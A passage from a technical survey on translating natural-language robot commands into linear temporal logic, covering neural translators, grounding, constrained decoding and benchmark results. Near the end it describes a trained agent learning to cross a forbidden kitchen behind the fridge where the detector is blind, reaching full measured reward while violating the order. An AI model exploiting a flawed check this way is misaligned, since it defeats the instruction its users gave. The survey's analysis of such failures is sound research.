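Gopalan and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained the models on every command for a random subset of the 39 navigation formulas and tested them on the commands for the other formulas, repeating this ten times for subsets of various sizes. All the models did much worse than in cross-validation. Encoder-agnostic attention did best on average, but the researchers called generalising to unseen formulas an open challenge. Many of the 39 formulas came from colour swapping, so a held-out formula could differ from a training formula only in its colours. Some of the failures were therefore probably failures to substitute one colour for another, the easier of the two skills.

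GloVe vectors helped here, although they had not helped in cross-validation. Gopalan found that the vectors brought large gains when the model had few formulas to learn from, and expected the simpler models would have benefited from the vectors too. The thesis attributes the remaining failures to the networks' inability to learn compositionally, that is, to learn what each part means and combine the parts in new ways.

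The model also often produced invalid formulas for unusually long commands. The longest navigation command had 27 words and punctuation marks. The encoder has to carry information about the start of the sentence through every later update, and that information degrades. Feeding the words in reverse order raised accuracy slightly but did not solve the problem.

The models also sometimes got the structure right but swapped the rooms, so that the robot would head for the room it should avoid and avoid its destination. This tended to happen with sentences that had small grammatical errors or lacked a word such as "room" after the colour. Swaps are more dangerous in practice than invalid formulas, because a program that reads formulas will reject an invalid one immediately, but a formula with its rooms swapped is still valid and the robot will carry it out.

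The translator worked on a real robot, a small wheeled machine that followed spoken commands in a space with four coloured rooms, using speech recognition, the trained network and a planner in real time. The simulated block-moving robot was less reliable. It eventually began picking up red blocks under a formula that required it to leave them, because of a fault in GLTL rather than in the translation.

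### Landmarks, rooms and floors

People also mix large and small places in one instruction, as in "go to the kitchen before going to the second floor". Oh, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, built a system for such commands in a simulated building. A landmark is a single grid cell, a room is a group of cells, and a floor is a group of rooms. An instruction to pass through landmark 1, carry on to the red room and finish in the blue room becomes

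F(landmark_1 ∧ F(red_room ∧ F blue_room)).

Their translator used the same kind of encoder and decoder. They collected 810 commands from 120 crowd workers for 27 formulas, then swapped place names to get 6,185 commands for 343 formulas.

The new idea was how the system plans. It turns the formula into a task automaton and treats each move between automaton states as a separate problem, which it solves at the coarsest level that still covers every place involved. In the example, it has to plan cell by cell to reach landmark 1, but it can plan room by room for the later trip from the red room to the blue room.

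Oh and colleagues compared their method with a planner that always works cell by cell, on 100 random tasks in each of two buildings. Their method was faster on 72 tasks in the small building (72 cells) and on 86 in the large one (3,600 cells). When the tasks mentioned only rooms and floors, the counts rose to 95 and 100. The paper's headline claim of a speed-up in over 95% of tasks fits only these room-and-floor tasks.

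The 2019 paper reports that translation accuracy dropped on held-out formulas but gives no figures. *Hierarchical planning with state abstractions for temporal task specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same system, reports 92.2% accuracy on formulas seen in training and 68.3% on unseen ones. The 343 formulas were made from 27 originals, an average of about 13 versions each. Unless the researchers held out whole families, most of the unseen formulas differed from familiar ones only in their place names. In that case, the model got almost a third of the unseen formulas wrong on a test that mainly required it to substitute place names.

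Word order caused swaps here too. "Avoid the blue room until you go to landmark 1" means ¬blue_room U landmark_1. Some workers phrased the same command as "until you go to landmark 1, always avoid the blue room". The model occasionally translated this as ¬landmark_1 U blue_room, which would keep the robot away from the landmark until it had entered the room it was supposed to avoid.

### Learning from routes instead of formulas

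Pairing sentences with formulas is slow and expensive, and crowd workers make mistakes at it. In *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020) instead trained a model on sentences paired with routes. The model proposed formulas for each sentence and received a reward of 1 for each formula that the route satisfied and 0 otherwise.

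To check a formula against a route, they used progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that it expresses what remains to be done. If σ is the set of propositions true at the current step, the main rules are:

- prog(σ, p) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ).
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

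Since F φ is short for true U φ, it progresses to prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ. Either φ holds at this step, or F φ must hold at the next.

The instruction "go past the museum and then to the square" corresponds to the formula F(m ∧ F s). Suppose a route has the trace ∅, {m}, {s}. At the first step neither place is present, so the formula doesn't change. At the museum it becomes F s ∨ F(m ∧ F s), which simplifies to F s, because any route that satisfies the second part also satisfies the first. At the square F s becomes true, and the route earns the reward. If a route visited the square first and the museum second, F s would still be unsatisfied at the end, so the reward would be 0. Prohibitions such as G ¬k never become true along the way, so Patel and colleagues checked that they held at every step.

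For each sentence, the model searched for candidate formulas with a beam of 20, keeping the 20 most promising partial formulas at each step. Training then made the rewarded candidates more likely. The decoder wrote operators after their arguments, so that a ∧ F b became a, b, F, ∧, and it could choose an operator only when enough arguments were available. This made every formula it produced syntactically valid, which removed one of the 2018 system's errors.

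Some wrong formulas can still earn a reward of 1, however. Suppose the model translates the museum sentence as F s, which leaves out the museum. Any route that passes the museum and then reaches the square also satisfies F s, so this formula earns 1 too. Whenever one formula implies another, correct routes alone give no reason to prefer the stronger one. Incorrect routes could provide a reason, and Patel and colleagues had some, because they had shown each worker two routes and asked for an instruction that described one and ruled out the other. But their training algorithm checks candidate formulas only against the correct route.

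They tested the method on maps of ten US cities, with 18,060 samples in all. The program that generated the routes did not always choose the shortest path, because otherwise a model could have ignored most of the sentence and headed straight for the destination. For comparison, they trained a classifier that predicted only the final landmark and left the route to a planner.

On 100 new routes per city, the share of runs in which the robot ended in the right place ranged from 69% in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to 90% in Philadelphia. The average over the ten cities is about 80%, although the paper's abstract gives 76.9%. The classifier averaged about 69%. It had particular trouble with sentences like "go to A after going to B", where the destination comes first.

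These percentages are not comparable with the 2018 scores. They count runs that ended at the right landmark, and a robot following F s can do that without going near the museum. The edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the robot's path into the correct one, is better evidence. It averaged about 1.7 for the new model and 3.3 for the classifier, so the formulas evidently captured a good deal about the route as well as the destination.

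Results were mixed on SAIL, an older set of instructions for walking through simulated corridors. The model reached the right place for 66.9% of single sentences, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier system, and for 20.2% of full paragraphs, compared with 31.9%. On 476 sentences with words such as "until" and "finally", it followed the route more closely than a model that translated sentences directly into actions, with an average edit distance of 1.27 against 3.91.

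Patel and colleagues trained a separate model for each city, with a vocabulary of logical operators and that city's landmarks. The model had no symbols for landmarks elsewhere, so a new city required new routes, sentences and training. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) identifies this fixed vocabulary as the obstacle and uses lifting, which replaces the names with placeholders so that the model has to translate only the structure of the sentence.

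## Translating with pretrained language models

The networks of 2018 to 2020 learned English from a few hundred or a few thousand commands. A pretrained language model has already learned English from a huge amount of ordinary text, so it only has to learn how sentences map to formulas. Researchers now prompt a large model to write the formula, fine-tune a small model on pairs of sentences and formulas, restrict a model's output to the grammar of LTL, or use a classifier to choose the operators without generating text.

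### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting needs no training data. The prompt contains the sentence, some instructions and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model writes a formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each prompt included two solved examples, each model made five independent attempts per requirement, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but this helps only if someone can identify the correct formula among the five.

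The best models also run in remote data centres, which a robot may be unable to reach. Small models can run on the robot but perform poorly with prompting alone. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) prompted 20 local models with up to 9 billion parameters, and none scored above 57.5% on any of three benchmarks.

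Fine-tuning continues training a small model on pairs of sentences and formulas. The pairs are expensive to collect, so Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, started from a list of formulas and turned each into stiff but accurate English, using simple rules where possible and human annotations (at most 12 per dataset) elsewhere. They had GPT-3 write ten paraphrases of each sentence, then fine-tuned BART-large, a language model with 406 million parameters, on the paraphrases and their formulas.

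They tested the result on the human-written commands that Gopalan's and Oh's groups had collected. With only synthetic training data, BART correctly translated 69% of Oh's navigation commands, 78% of the Cleanup World commands and 81% of the block-moving commands. The 2018 network, trained on the same data, correctly translated 22%, 53% and 32%. When both models were trained on human commands instead, BART scored only two to four points higher. Pretraining therefore helped most when the training sentences differed from the test sentences. Without the paraphrases, BART's score on the navigation commands fell from 69% to 29%.

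Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the source sentence orders the robot to go to the blue or red room and finally to the yellow one. A paraphrase says only that the robot must visit the blue or red room before it can reach the yellow one. A robot that stays out of all three rooms complies with the paraphrase but disobeys the original, yet the training data pairs both sentences with the same formula.

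Schön and colleagues later added a filter for this, keeping a paraphrase only if a separate call to Claude Opus 5.5 that did not see the original formula translated the paraphrase back into an equivalent formula. Of 7,780 paraphrases, 7,488 passed. The filter presumably also removes some good paraphrases that Opus mistranslates, which would make the training sentences slightly easier than real ones.

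### When two formulas count as the same

Like Gopalan and colleagues, Pan and colleagues scored translations by exact match. They noted that this may be too strict, because reordering the parts of a formula can leave its meaning unchanged. For the kitchen order, these two formulas differ as strings but agree in meaning:

F l ∧ G ¬k

¬F k ∧ F l

The second formula swaps the two parts and writes G ¬k as ¬F k. The formula with the misplaced negation, F l ∧ ¬G k, contains exactly the same symbols as the first formula but means something else. String similarity is therefore a poor guide to how close two formulas are in meaning.

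Comparing formulas by structure can make an accurate model look inconsistent. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often pairs of a model's five tries had the same structure, ignoring the names of the propositions. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of the six models but had the lowest agreement, at 37%. It often expressed the same meaning in different ways.

The alternative is to test for semantic equivalence, which means that exactly the same traces satisfy both formulas. To compare φ and ψ, a program can search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. It builds a Büchi automaton for φ ∧ ¬ψ and another for ψ ∧ ¬φ. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. It accepts at least one trace exactly when it can reach an accepting state that lies on a loop. If neither automaton can reach such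 a state, the formulas are equivalent. If one can, following the path to the loop and then repeating the loop forever gives a counterexample. For the correct kitchen formula and the one with the misplaced negation, the search could return ∅, {k}, {l}, {l}, …, the trace of a robot that crosses the kitchen and then stays in the living room.

Schön and colleagues use this test, as do Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Both groups run it with Spot, a software library for LTL, and interpret formulas over infinite traces. This can be too strict for tasks that end. For instance, G F n and F G n mean the same thing on finite traces, but this test would count them as different.

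An equivalence test also depends on the reference formula, which records only one reading of the sentence. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested one configuration of their translator on 36 difficult sentences. It scored 50.0% when they accepted only the reference reading and 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible readings.

### Restricting the output to the grammar

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In ordinary generation, it can leave out a bracket or add an explanation. Pan and colleagues prevented this by allowing only tokens that continued a formula on their list, which works for a few hundred known formulas. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses the grammar of the logic instead, so the model can also write unlisted formulas.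 Its system, GraFT, first replaces the names in a sentence with placeholders, then translates the sentence with a fine-tuned T5 model. The grammar reduces the model's choices at each step from a vocabulary of 32,182 tokens to between 1 and 20.

Here is how the restriction works on the kitchen order, with a simplified grammar and k and l as the only propositions.

| Written so far | Tokens the grammar allows next | Correct choice |
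|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | ¬, X, F, G, (, k, l | F |
| F | ¬, X, F, G, (, k, l | l |
| F l | ∧, ∨, →, U, end | ∧ |
| F l ∧ | ¬, X, F, G, (, k, l | G |
| F l ∧ G | ¬, X, F, G, (, k, l | ¬ |
| F l ∧ G ¬ | ¬, X, F, G, (, k, l | k |
| F l ∧ G ¬k | ∧, ∨, →, U, end | end |

At each step the model gives every token v a score z_v. The decoder sets the scores of forbidden tokens to −∞ and turns the rest into probabilities:

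p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summing over the allowed tokens u.

Forbidden tokens have probability zero, and the "end" token is available only when the formula is complete, so any output that reaches "end" is well formed.

But the grammar contains no information about the sentence being translated. After "F l ∧" it allows ¬ as well as G, so the decoder can produce F l ∧ ¬G k. It can also produce F k ∧ G ¬l, which requires the robot to visit the kitchen and never enter the living room.

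Restricting the decoder to the grammar can make a wrong formula more likely. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the decoder rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how likely the valid continuations are. Suppose that after "F l ∧" the model gives ¬ a probability of 0.55 and G a probability of 0.45. After ¬, it continues with "enter(kitchen)", which the grammar forbids, 90% of the time and with G k 10% of the time. After G, it always continues with ¬k. Without the restriction, the model would write the correct formula, F l ∧ G ¬k, 45% of the time and the wrong one, F l ∧ ¬G k, 5.5% of the time. If we kept only its valid formulas, 89% would be correct. With the step-by-step restriction, ¬ keeps its probability of 0.55, but G k becomes the only way to continue. The decoder then writes the wrong formula 55% of the time, or every time if it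 is greedy.

The guarantee is also limited in practice because programs usually cap the length of the output. The grammar ensures that the model can still complete the formula, but the model may reach the cap first. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how many more tokens each partial output needs and discarding those that need too many. If only one token remained after "F l ∧", such a decoder would have to choose k or l. Choosing k would give F l ∧ k, which is well formed but requires the robot to start in the kitchen.

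GraFT also applies the restriction during training, using the correct earlier symbols to work out which tokens are valid. This can't increase the training loss, −log p′(y) for the correct token y, because removing other tokens from the sum can't lower the probability of y. But the restriction would lower an untrained model's loss too, so accuracy is better evidence of learning. With 500 training pairs, GraFT scored 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0% on three datasets, compared with 93.0%, 83.8% and 80.4% for NL2TL, an earlier system. With 2,000 pairs it scored at least 99.1% on all three. GraFT also uses a different method to find the names in a sentence, so the improvement over NL2TL can't be attributed to the grammar alone.

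English and colleagues then trained on two datasets and tested on the third. GraFT scored 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2% on the unseen dataset, better than NL2TL but far below 99%. The change of domain can't explain the whole drop, because in this experiment GraFT also scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it had trained on. Still, the near-perfect scores evidently depended on favourable training conditions. The three datasets contain only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so nearly all of them can appear in the training data.

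Andresel and colleagues tested grammar restriction on four small models without fine-tuning. They put the grammar in the prompt and enforced it during decoding with a tool called SynCode. All four models wrote more valid formulas but fewer correct ones than with a plain prompt. For the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, validity rose from 95.7% to 97.1% while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

The prompt, rather than restricted decoding, seems to have caused the drop in accuracy. With the grammar in the prompt and no enforcement, Qwen's accuracy was only 34.2%, so enforcement recovered part of the loss. Adding similar solved examples to the prompt helped more, raising accuracy to 75.7%. Even with SynCode, the weakest model, Mistral-7B, wrote valid formulas only 15.7% of the time, so an implementation can fall far short of the theoretical guarantee.

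### Choosing operators by classification

Schön and colleagues' translators don't generate text. They use Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already built formulas from a series of questions, but it used large language models to answer them. A classifier needs much less computation because it doesn't write its answers token by token.

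The one-pass translator works from a fixed catalogue of questions. For the kitchen order, the relevant questions and answers would be:

- Must the robot visit somewhere? Yes.
- Where? The living room.
- Is there somewhere it must never go? Yes.
- Where? The kitchen.

A simple program inserts the places into the templates F p and G ¬p and joins the results with ∧, giving F l ∧ G ¬k. An expert writes the templates in advance, so the translator can't misplace the negation in G ¬k, but it can still swap the rooms, or choose the "avoid until" template and produce ¬k U l. Schön and colleagues modified Laya to answer the whole catalogue in one pass through the network.

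A catalogue can't cover every way of nesting one pattern inside another. For more complicated instructions, the level-by-level translator builds the formula as a tree from the top down, choosing the symbols for all open positions on a level in a single pass. For the kitchen order it would choose ∧ first, then F and G, then l and ¬, and finally k. At the sixteenth level, or earlier if the formula is getting too long, it can choose only propositions, so every formula gets finished. This flexibility makes the misplaced negation possible again, since the translator could choose ¬ on the second level and G on the third. An early mistake also affects every choice below it.

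Both translators always produce a well-formed formula, but neither can express everything. Let E be the event that the translator can express some formula equivalent to the intended one. Then

accuracy = P(E) × P(correct | E) ≤ P(E).

Accuracy can't exceed P(E), the share of intended formulas that the translator can express. If a fifth of a household's orders need a pattern that the catalogue lacks, training can't raise the one-pass translator's accuracy above 80%. A larger catalogue is the remedy when P(E) is low, but if P(correct | E) is low, the translator needs more or better training data.

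### Results on three benchmarks

Schön and colleagues compared their translators with fine-tuned local language models and with two large cloud models. They scored every output by semantic equivalence.

- Open APs contains 678 instructions from Sundarsingh and colleagues for a robot that visits numbered places, moves objects and takes photos. The one-pass translator can express 674 of the reference formulas, so P(E) is about 99.4%.
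- Unseen Patterns contains 1,992 sentences based on data from Bayat and colleagues, with eight wordings for each of 249 nested formulas about coloured regions. No test formula has the same operator structure as a training formula, so this benchmark requires the level-by-level translator.
- Mine Rover contains 599 commands for an underground inspection robot, which a language model paraphrased. Each command combines up to three instances of eleven families of patterns. The one-pass translator's catalogue covers all of them by design.

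| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best fine-tuned local language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |

The cloud models did best on all three benchmarks without any fine-tuning, and GPT-6 Astra did so on a low reasoning setting. The classifier's advantage is that it runs on the robot. On a laptop, the one-pass translator took 0.055 seconds per instruction on Open APs, compared with 0.26 seconds for Qwen. But the level-by-level translator was slower than Qwen on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, taking 7.5 seconds per instruction compared with Qwen's 1.9.

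On Open APs, the limited catalogue accounts for at most 0.6 points of the classifier's 20-point error. The translator must also choose from names that a hand-written rule extracts from the sentence, and for 1.8% of the instructions the rule missed a name that the formula needed. So most of the mistakes were wrong choices made when the right option was available. Schön and colleagues had looked at the reference formulas while designing the catalogue, which could have inflated the score, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 79.1%, on the 452 instructions not used in the design.

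The Mine Rover result depends more on the design of the test, because the same catalogue defines both the commands and the formulas the translator can express. A real operator might ask for something outside the catalogue, and the translator could then only produce a wrong formula.

Unseen Patterns is the hardest benchmark for every translator in the table. One reason is that Bayat and colleagues generated its formulas at random, with up to nine nested temporal operators, whereas most instructions to robots follow a few familiar patterns. They tested five large models on a version of the benchmark with placeholders instead of colours and found that accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, and as their automata grew. The length of the English sentence had a much weaker effect.

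The trained translators also do poorly on formulas with unfamiliar structures. When Schön and colleagues trained theirs only on the original 4,680 sentences, it scored 44.1%, and in the training run they analysed, 96% of the errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. More varied training data helped. Adding 16,000 rule-generated sentences and the 7,488 filtered paraphrases raised the score to 66.3%, although none of the new sentences used the structure of a test formula.

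Some of the remaining errors may come from the wording of the benchmark's English sentences. Bayat and colleagues' prompt includes the example "If p holds, then from that point on q must always hold", with p → G q as the correct formula. That formula checks p only at the first step. Many readers would take the sentence to apply whenever p becomes true, but the formula for that reading, G(p → G q), would count as wrong. Bayat and colleagues also had to rewrite 29.3% of their paraphrases after inspecting those that every model had failed on, which raised average accuracy by about ten points.

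Taken at face value, the scores on Unseen Patterns mean that the local classifier produces a wrong formula for about one instruction in three, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for about one in four. On the Mine Rover commands, some of which involve placing explosives, error rates are much lower, at 4.6% for the classifier and 2.8% for Opus. But if errors were independent, a rover using Opus would still receive at least one wrong formula in about a quarter of ten-command shifts.

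These results supersede the scores of the 2018 and 2019 networks, and of Pan and colleagues' BART, as a guide to what translators can do. They also supersede poor results from older prompted models, such as the 14.7% that *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports for GPT-4o and Bayat and colleagues' 48.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the version with coloured regions. The 74.0% for Opus 5.5 comes from a subset of formulas and a different prompt, so the gap between the two Opus scores doesn't measure progress exactly. GraFT's 99% still stands for its own datasets, but it mainly measures how well a model handles new wordings of familiar formulas.

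## Tying the words to things the agent can detect

The formula F l ∧ G ¬k is right for the kitchen order only if l is true in the living room and k is true in the kitchen. If the software ties k to the pantry, the robot will stay out of the pantry and may cross the kitchen on every run. If k is tied to the kitchen but its detector is unreliable, some crossings go unrecorded. Training may not reveal either fault, because the reward depends on the same faulty propositions. The agent can reach a measured satisfaction probability of 1 while still crossing the kitchen and scuffing the floor.

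Grounding here means tying each proposition to a condition the agent can detect. Liu and colleagues also use the word for the whole process of turning a sentence into a formula.

### From phrases to detectors

For the kitchen order, the usual steps are:

1. Find the phrases that refer to things: "the living room" and "the kitchen".
2. Replace them with placeholders, giving "go to A but avoid B". This is lifting.
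3. Translate the lifted sentence into F A ∧ G ¬B.
4. Match each phrase to an entry in a list of known places or conditions, so that A becomes living_room and B becomes kitchen.
5. Supply a labelling function that tests, in each state, whether the robot is in each of those rooms.

Lifted sentences contain no names, so sentences about different buildings can train the same translator. But a robot can't run a lifted formula such as G(p → F q) until someone specifies what p and q stand for, so *NeuroNL2LTL* gives its translator a description of every proposition along with the sentence.

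### Templates with slots

*Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL*, by Hsiung and colleagues, was an early lifted approach. At the time, the usual way to handle an unfamiliar name was CopyNet, a network that can copy words from the sentence into the formula. Copying works for "go to the park", where "park" can serve as the proposition, but not for "putting the ball in the small bucket", which needs a proposition such as ball_in_small_bucket that isn't in the sentence. The number of such compound propositions grows exponentially with the number of objects and attributes, so listing them in advance is impractical.

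Hsiung and colleagues used a network to translate the sentence into a contextual query, written like a function call, such as ship(ball, small bucket, dock). Each kind of query has an LTL template with slots for the objects. The system builds the template from a single example of a query and its formula by matching each object in the query to its slots in the formula. The objects in the example must all be different, or the system can't distinguish the slots.

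The training set had 1,920 commands for moving objects and 840 for navigation, and the test set had 1,764 and 378 commands with unseen vocabulary. The method did better than CopyNet on the unseen objects when accurate groundings were supplied separately. It also needs a person to define a template for each kind of task, and a mistake in a template affects every command that uses it. For "ship", the template is F(c ∧ F(c ∧ d)), where c means that the object is in the container and d that the container is at its destination. This is equivalent to F(c ∧ d), even though the nesting suggests an order of events, because one step at which both are true satisfies the whole formula. A robot could therefore satisfy it by moving the empty container first and filling it on arrival.

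### Lang2LTL

Lang2LTL (Liu et al., 2023) became the standard modular design. It relied on GPT-4 and a 220-million-parameter version of T5, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but later systems divide the work in much the same way.

Lang2LTL starts with a database of landmarks. Each entry has an identifier k, a description z (such as a shop's street address and type of business) and a function f_k that returns 1 or 0 for each state. Together these functions make up the labelling function:

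L(s) = {k : f_k(s) = 1}.

For a drone in a city, f_k might test whether the drone is close to the landmark. The choice of test matters as much as the formula. If f_k measured the distance to a single point on a street, a drone told to avoid the street could cross it at the far end without making the proposition true.

The system then handles a command in three modules. The recognition module prompts GPT-4 to repeat the exact phrases that refer to landmarks. GPT-4 has to return "the store on Main Street" as one phrase, although it mentions both a store and a street.

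For matching, a language model turns each phrase r and each description z_k into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Writing g for this function, the system chooses the landmark with the highest cosine similarity:

k* = argmax_k g(r) · g(z_k) / (‖g(r)‖ ‖g(z_k)‖).

This might match "the store on Main Street" to walmart and "the bank" to chase. Because an argmax always returns something, a request for a pharmacy in a town without one would send the robot to the landmark with the most similar description, unless the system also applies a threshold. If two Starbucks branches have the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Liu and colleagues recommend that the robot ask the user instead.

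The translation module turns "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B). To train it, Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands covering 47 lifted formulas, which use placeholders such as A and B for places. They then permuted the placeholders to get 49,655 commands and 2,125 formulas. The fine-tuned models did best on new wordings of familiar formulas. All models did worse when the test formulas followed a familiar pattern but had a new structure, and worse still when the pattern was new. Only prompted GPT-3 and GPT-4 reached meaningful accuracy on new patterns, mostly on formulas that were short or shared parts with familiar patterns.

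The main test of the full system used 100 lifted commands for each of 21 cities, with that city's landmarks inserted. Other tests used two older sets of commands written by crowd workers, without training on either.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding the phrases, 21 cities | 98.0% |
| Matching phrases to landmarks, 21 cities | 98.2% |
| Whole system, 21 cities | 81.8% |
| Whole system, crowd workers' outdoor commands | 49.4% |
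| Whole system, Cleanup World | 78.3% |

Small errors add up when a command names several landmarks. If the 98.2% applies to single phrases and errors are independent, all four landmarks in a four-landmark command will be identified correctly about 93% of the time. The rest of the drop to 81.8% presumably comes mostly from translation.

The 98.2% also came from an easy test. GPT-4 wrote the test phrases from the database entries, turning a record of a Chinese restaurant on South King Street into "Chinese cafe on South King Street", and the matcher had to find the record each phrase came from. People who know a place may call it something that isn't in its record. The crowd workers' outdoor commands are a harder test, although the drop to 49.4% reflects both unfamiliar sentence structures and unfamiliar phrases. Gopalan and colleagues' network scored 95.5% on Cleanup World, which it was trained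 on.

Liu and colleagues also ran Lang2LTL on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each. The system correctly handled 52 of the 58 commands listed in their appendix. Twelve of the 52 were impossible, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", and the planner correctly rejected them. The system failed to translate the other six commands correctly. For example, it handled "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but not "visit counter at least six times".

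### Scoring each step separately

You can't tell from a single accuracy figure which step failed. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents VLTL-Bench, a benchmark with the correct answer after every step, from the same group as GraFT. Its three scenarios are a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. The group filled 43 sentence templates with actions and objects from each scenario. Each sentence comes with its lifted version, its formula with and without placeholders, a dictionary from placeholders to conditions, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

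In the table, the lifting score measures the overlap between the phrases a model found and the correct ones. The grounding rows give the best result for each scenario across three GPT models and two prompts.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic light | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (GPT-4.1-mini) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating the lifted sentence (NL2TL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
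| Grounding, single propositions | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding, every proposition in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together (NL2TL) | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Translation is perfect when the models are given sentences that have already been lifted, which isn't surprising with only 43 templates. Most of the loss comes from grounding. The warehouse is hardest because its sentences describe objects instead of using their official names, calling a bench a "long chair" and a wine glass a "glass for alcoholic beverage". These were small models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

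The last row of the table can't be the share of fully correct formulas. In the warehouse, at most 13.0% of sentences had every proposition right, yet the combined score is 46.2%. The combined scores match the results of the benchmark's verification test, apart from a small discrepancy for traffic lights (60.1% in one table and 60.8% in another). A formula passes that test if it is true on the satisfying trace and false on the violating one, and a wrong formula can do both. Take the warehouse formula

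G(deliver(bench, loading_dock) ∨ idle ∨ search(wine_glass)).

Suppose a translator writes search(cup) instead. The wrong formula passes if the robot idles throughout the satisfying trace and does none of these things at some step of the violating one. So the true drop from grounding may be larger than the drop shown in the last row.

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, tested Lang2LTL on the benchmark. Every lifted formula it produced was logically equivalent to the correct one. When the names also had to be right, accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for the warehouse.

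GinSign, the system the paper introduces, chooses the action first and then the objects, considering only objects of the right type. If a warehouse has 5 actions, 80 items and 10 shelves, "deliver" alone has 800 combinations of item and shelf, but GinSign makes one choice among 5, one among 80 and one among 10. A small classifier takes the list of options as part of its input, so a new building needs a new list but may not need a new model. GinSign scored 98.3%, 93.4% and 95.0% on the three scenarios.

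Those scores come from scenarios the classifier had trained on. When English and colleagues left one scenario out of training and tested the classifier on it, the classifier still chose the right object at least 94% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 61% and 73%. The gap may mean the classifier did badly on objects that rarely came up.

### When "avoid" is an action

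Lifting also has to decide where a phrase ends. The word "avoid" usually stands for G ¬, as in the kitchen order. VLTL-Bench's search-and-rescue scenario deliberately includes an action called avoid, which the robot can perform on a threat. One of its sentences says, roughly, that if the robot delivers aid and then requests help, it should "stay away from the active gas leak" in the step after that. The correct formula is

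G((deliver_aid(safe_rescuer) ∧ X get_help) → X X avoid(active_gas_leak)).

Here avoid(active_gas_leak) is a single proposition, and the formula requires it to be true at one step. If a translator lifts only "the active gas leak" and translates "stay away from" as G ¬, the resulting formula forbids the robot from ever going near the leak again.

The opposite mistake would be worse in the kitchen example. Suppose the lifting step turns "avoid the kitchen" into one proposition, avoid_kitchen, and the translator also negates it because the instruction is to avoid something, producing G ¬avoid_kitchen. This formula requires the robot never to avoid the kitchen. Exactly one of the two steps must handle the negation. GPT-4.1-mini's lifting score for search and rescue falls between its scores for the other two scenarios, so any effect of the trap on that model's lifting is too small to see in the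 averages.

### When the detector is wrong

Once every name is right, the agent still depends on its detectors. Suppose a kitchen detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of other steps. The chance that a harmless 100-step run triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The detector reports a violation of G ¬k in about 63% of runs in which the robot never enters the kitchen. Getting this below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000 steps.

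False alarms can also change what the agent learns. If the run ends when the robot reaches the living room, a shorter run has fewer chances of a false alarm. A random false alarm ends a run early, as a random expiry does, so at a 1% rate the agent would prefer the risky 10-step shortcut to the safe 100-step route, as it did under GLTL with μ = 0.01.

Missed detections hide violations. If the detector misses the robot on 10% of steps, a one-step visit to the kitchen goes unrecorded one time in ten. If the misses are independent, a three-step visit goes unrecorded one time in a thousand. But if the camera's view behind the fridge is blocked, the detector misses every step there, and an agent trained on its output can learn to cross the kitchen by going behind the fridge.

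| Formula | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬k | A harmless run counts as a violation | A real violation may go unrecorded |
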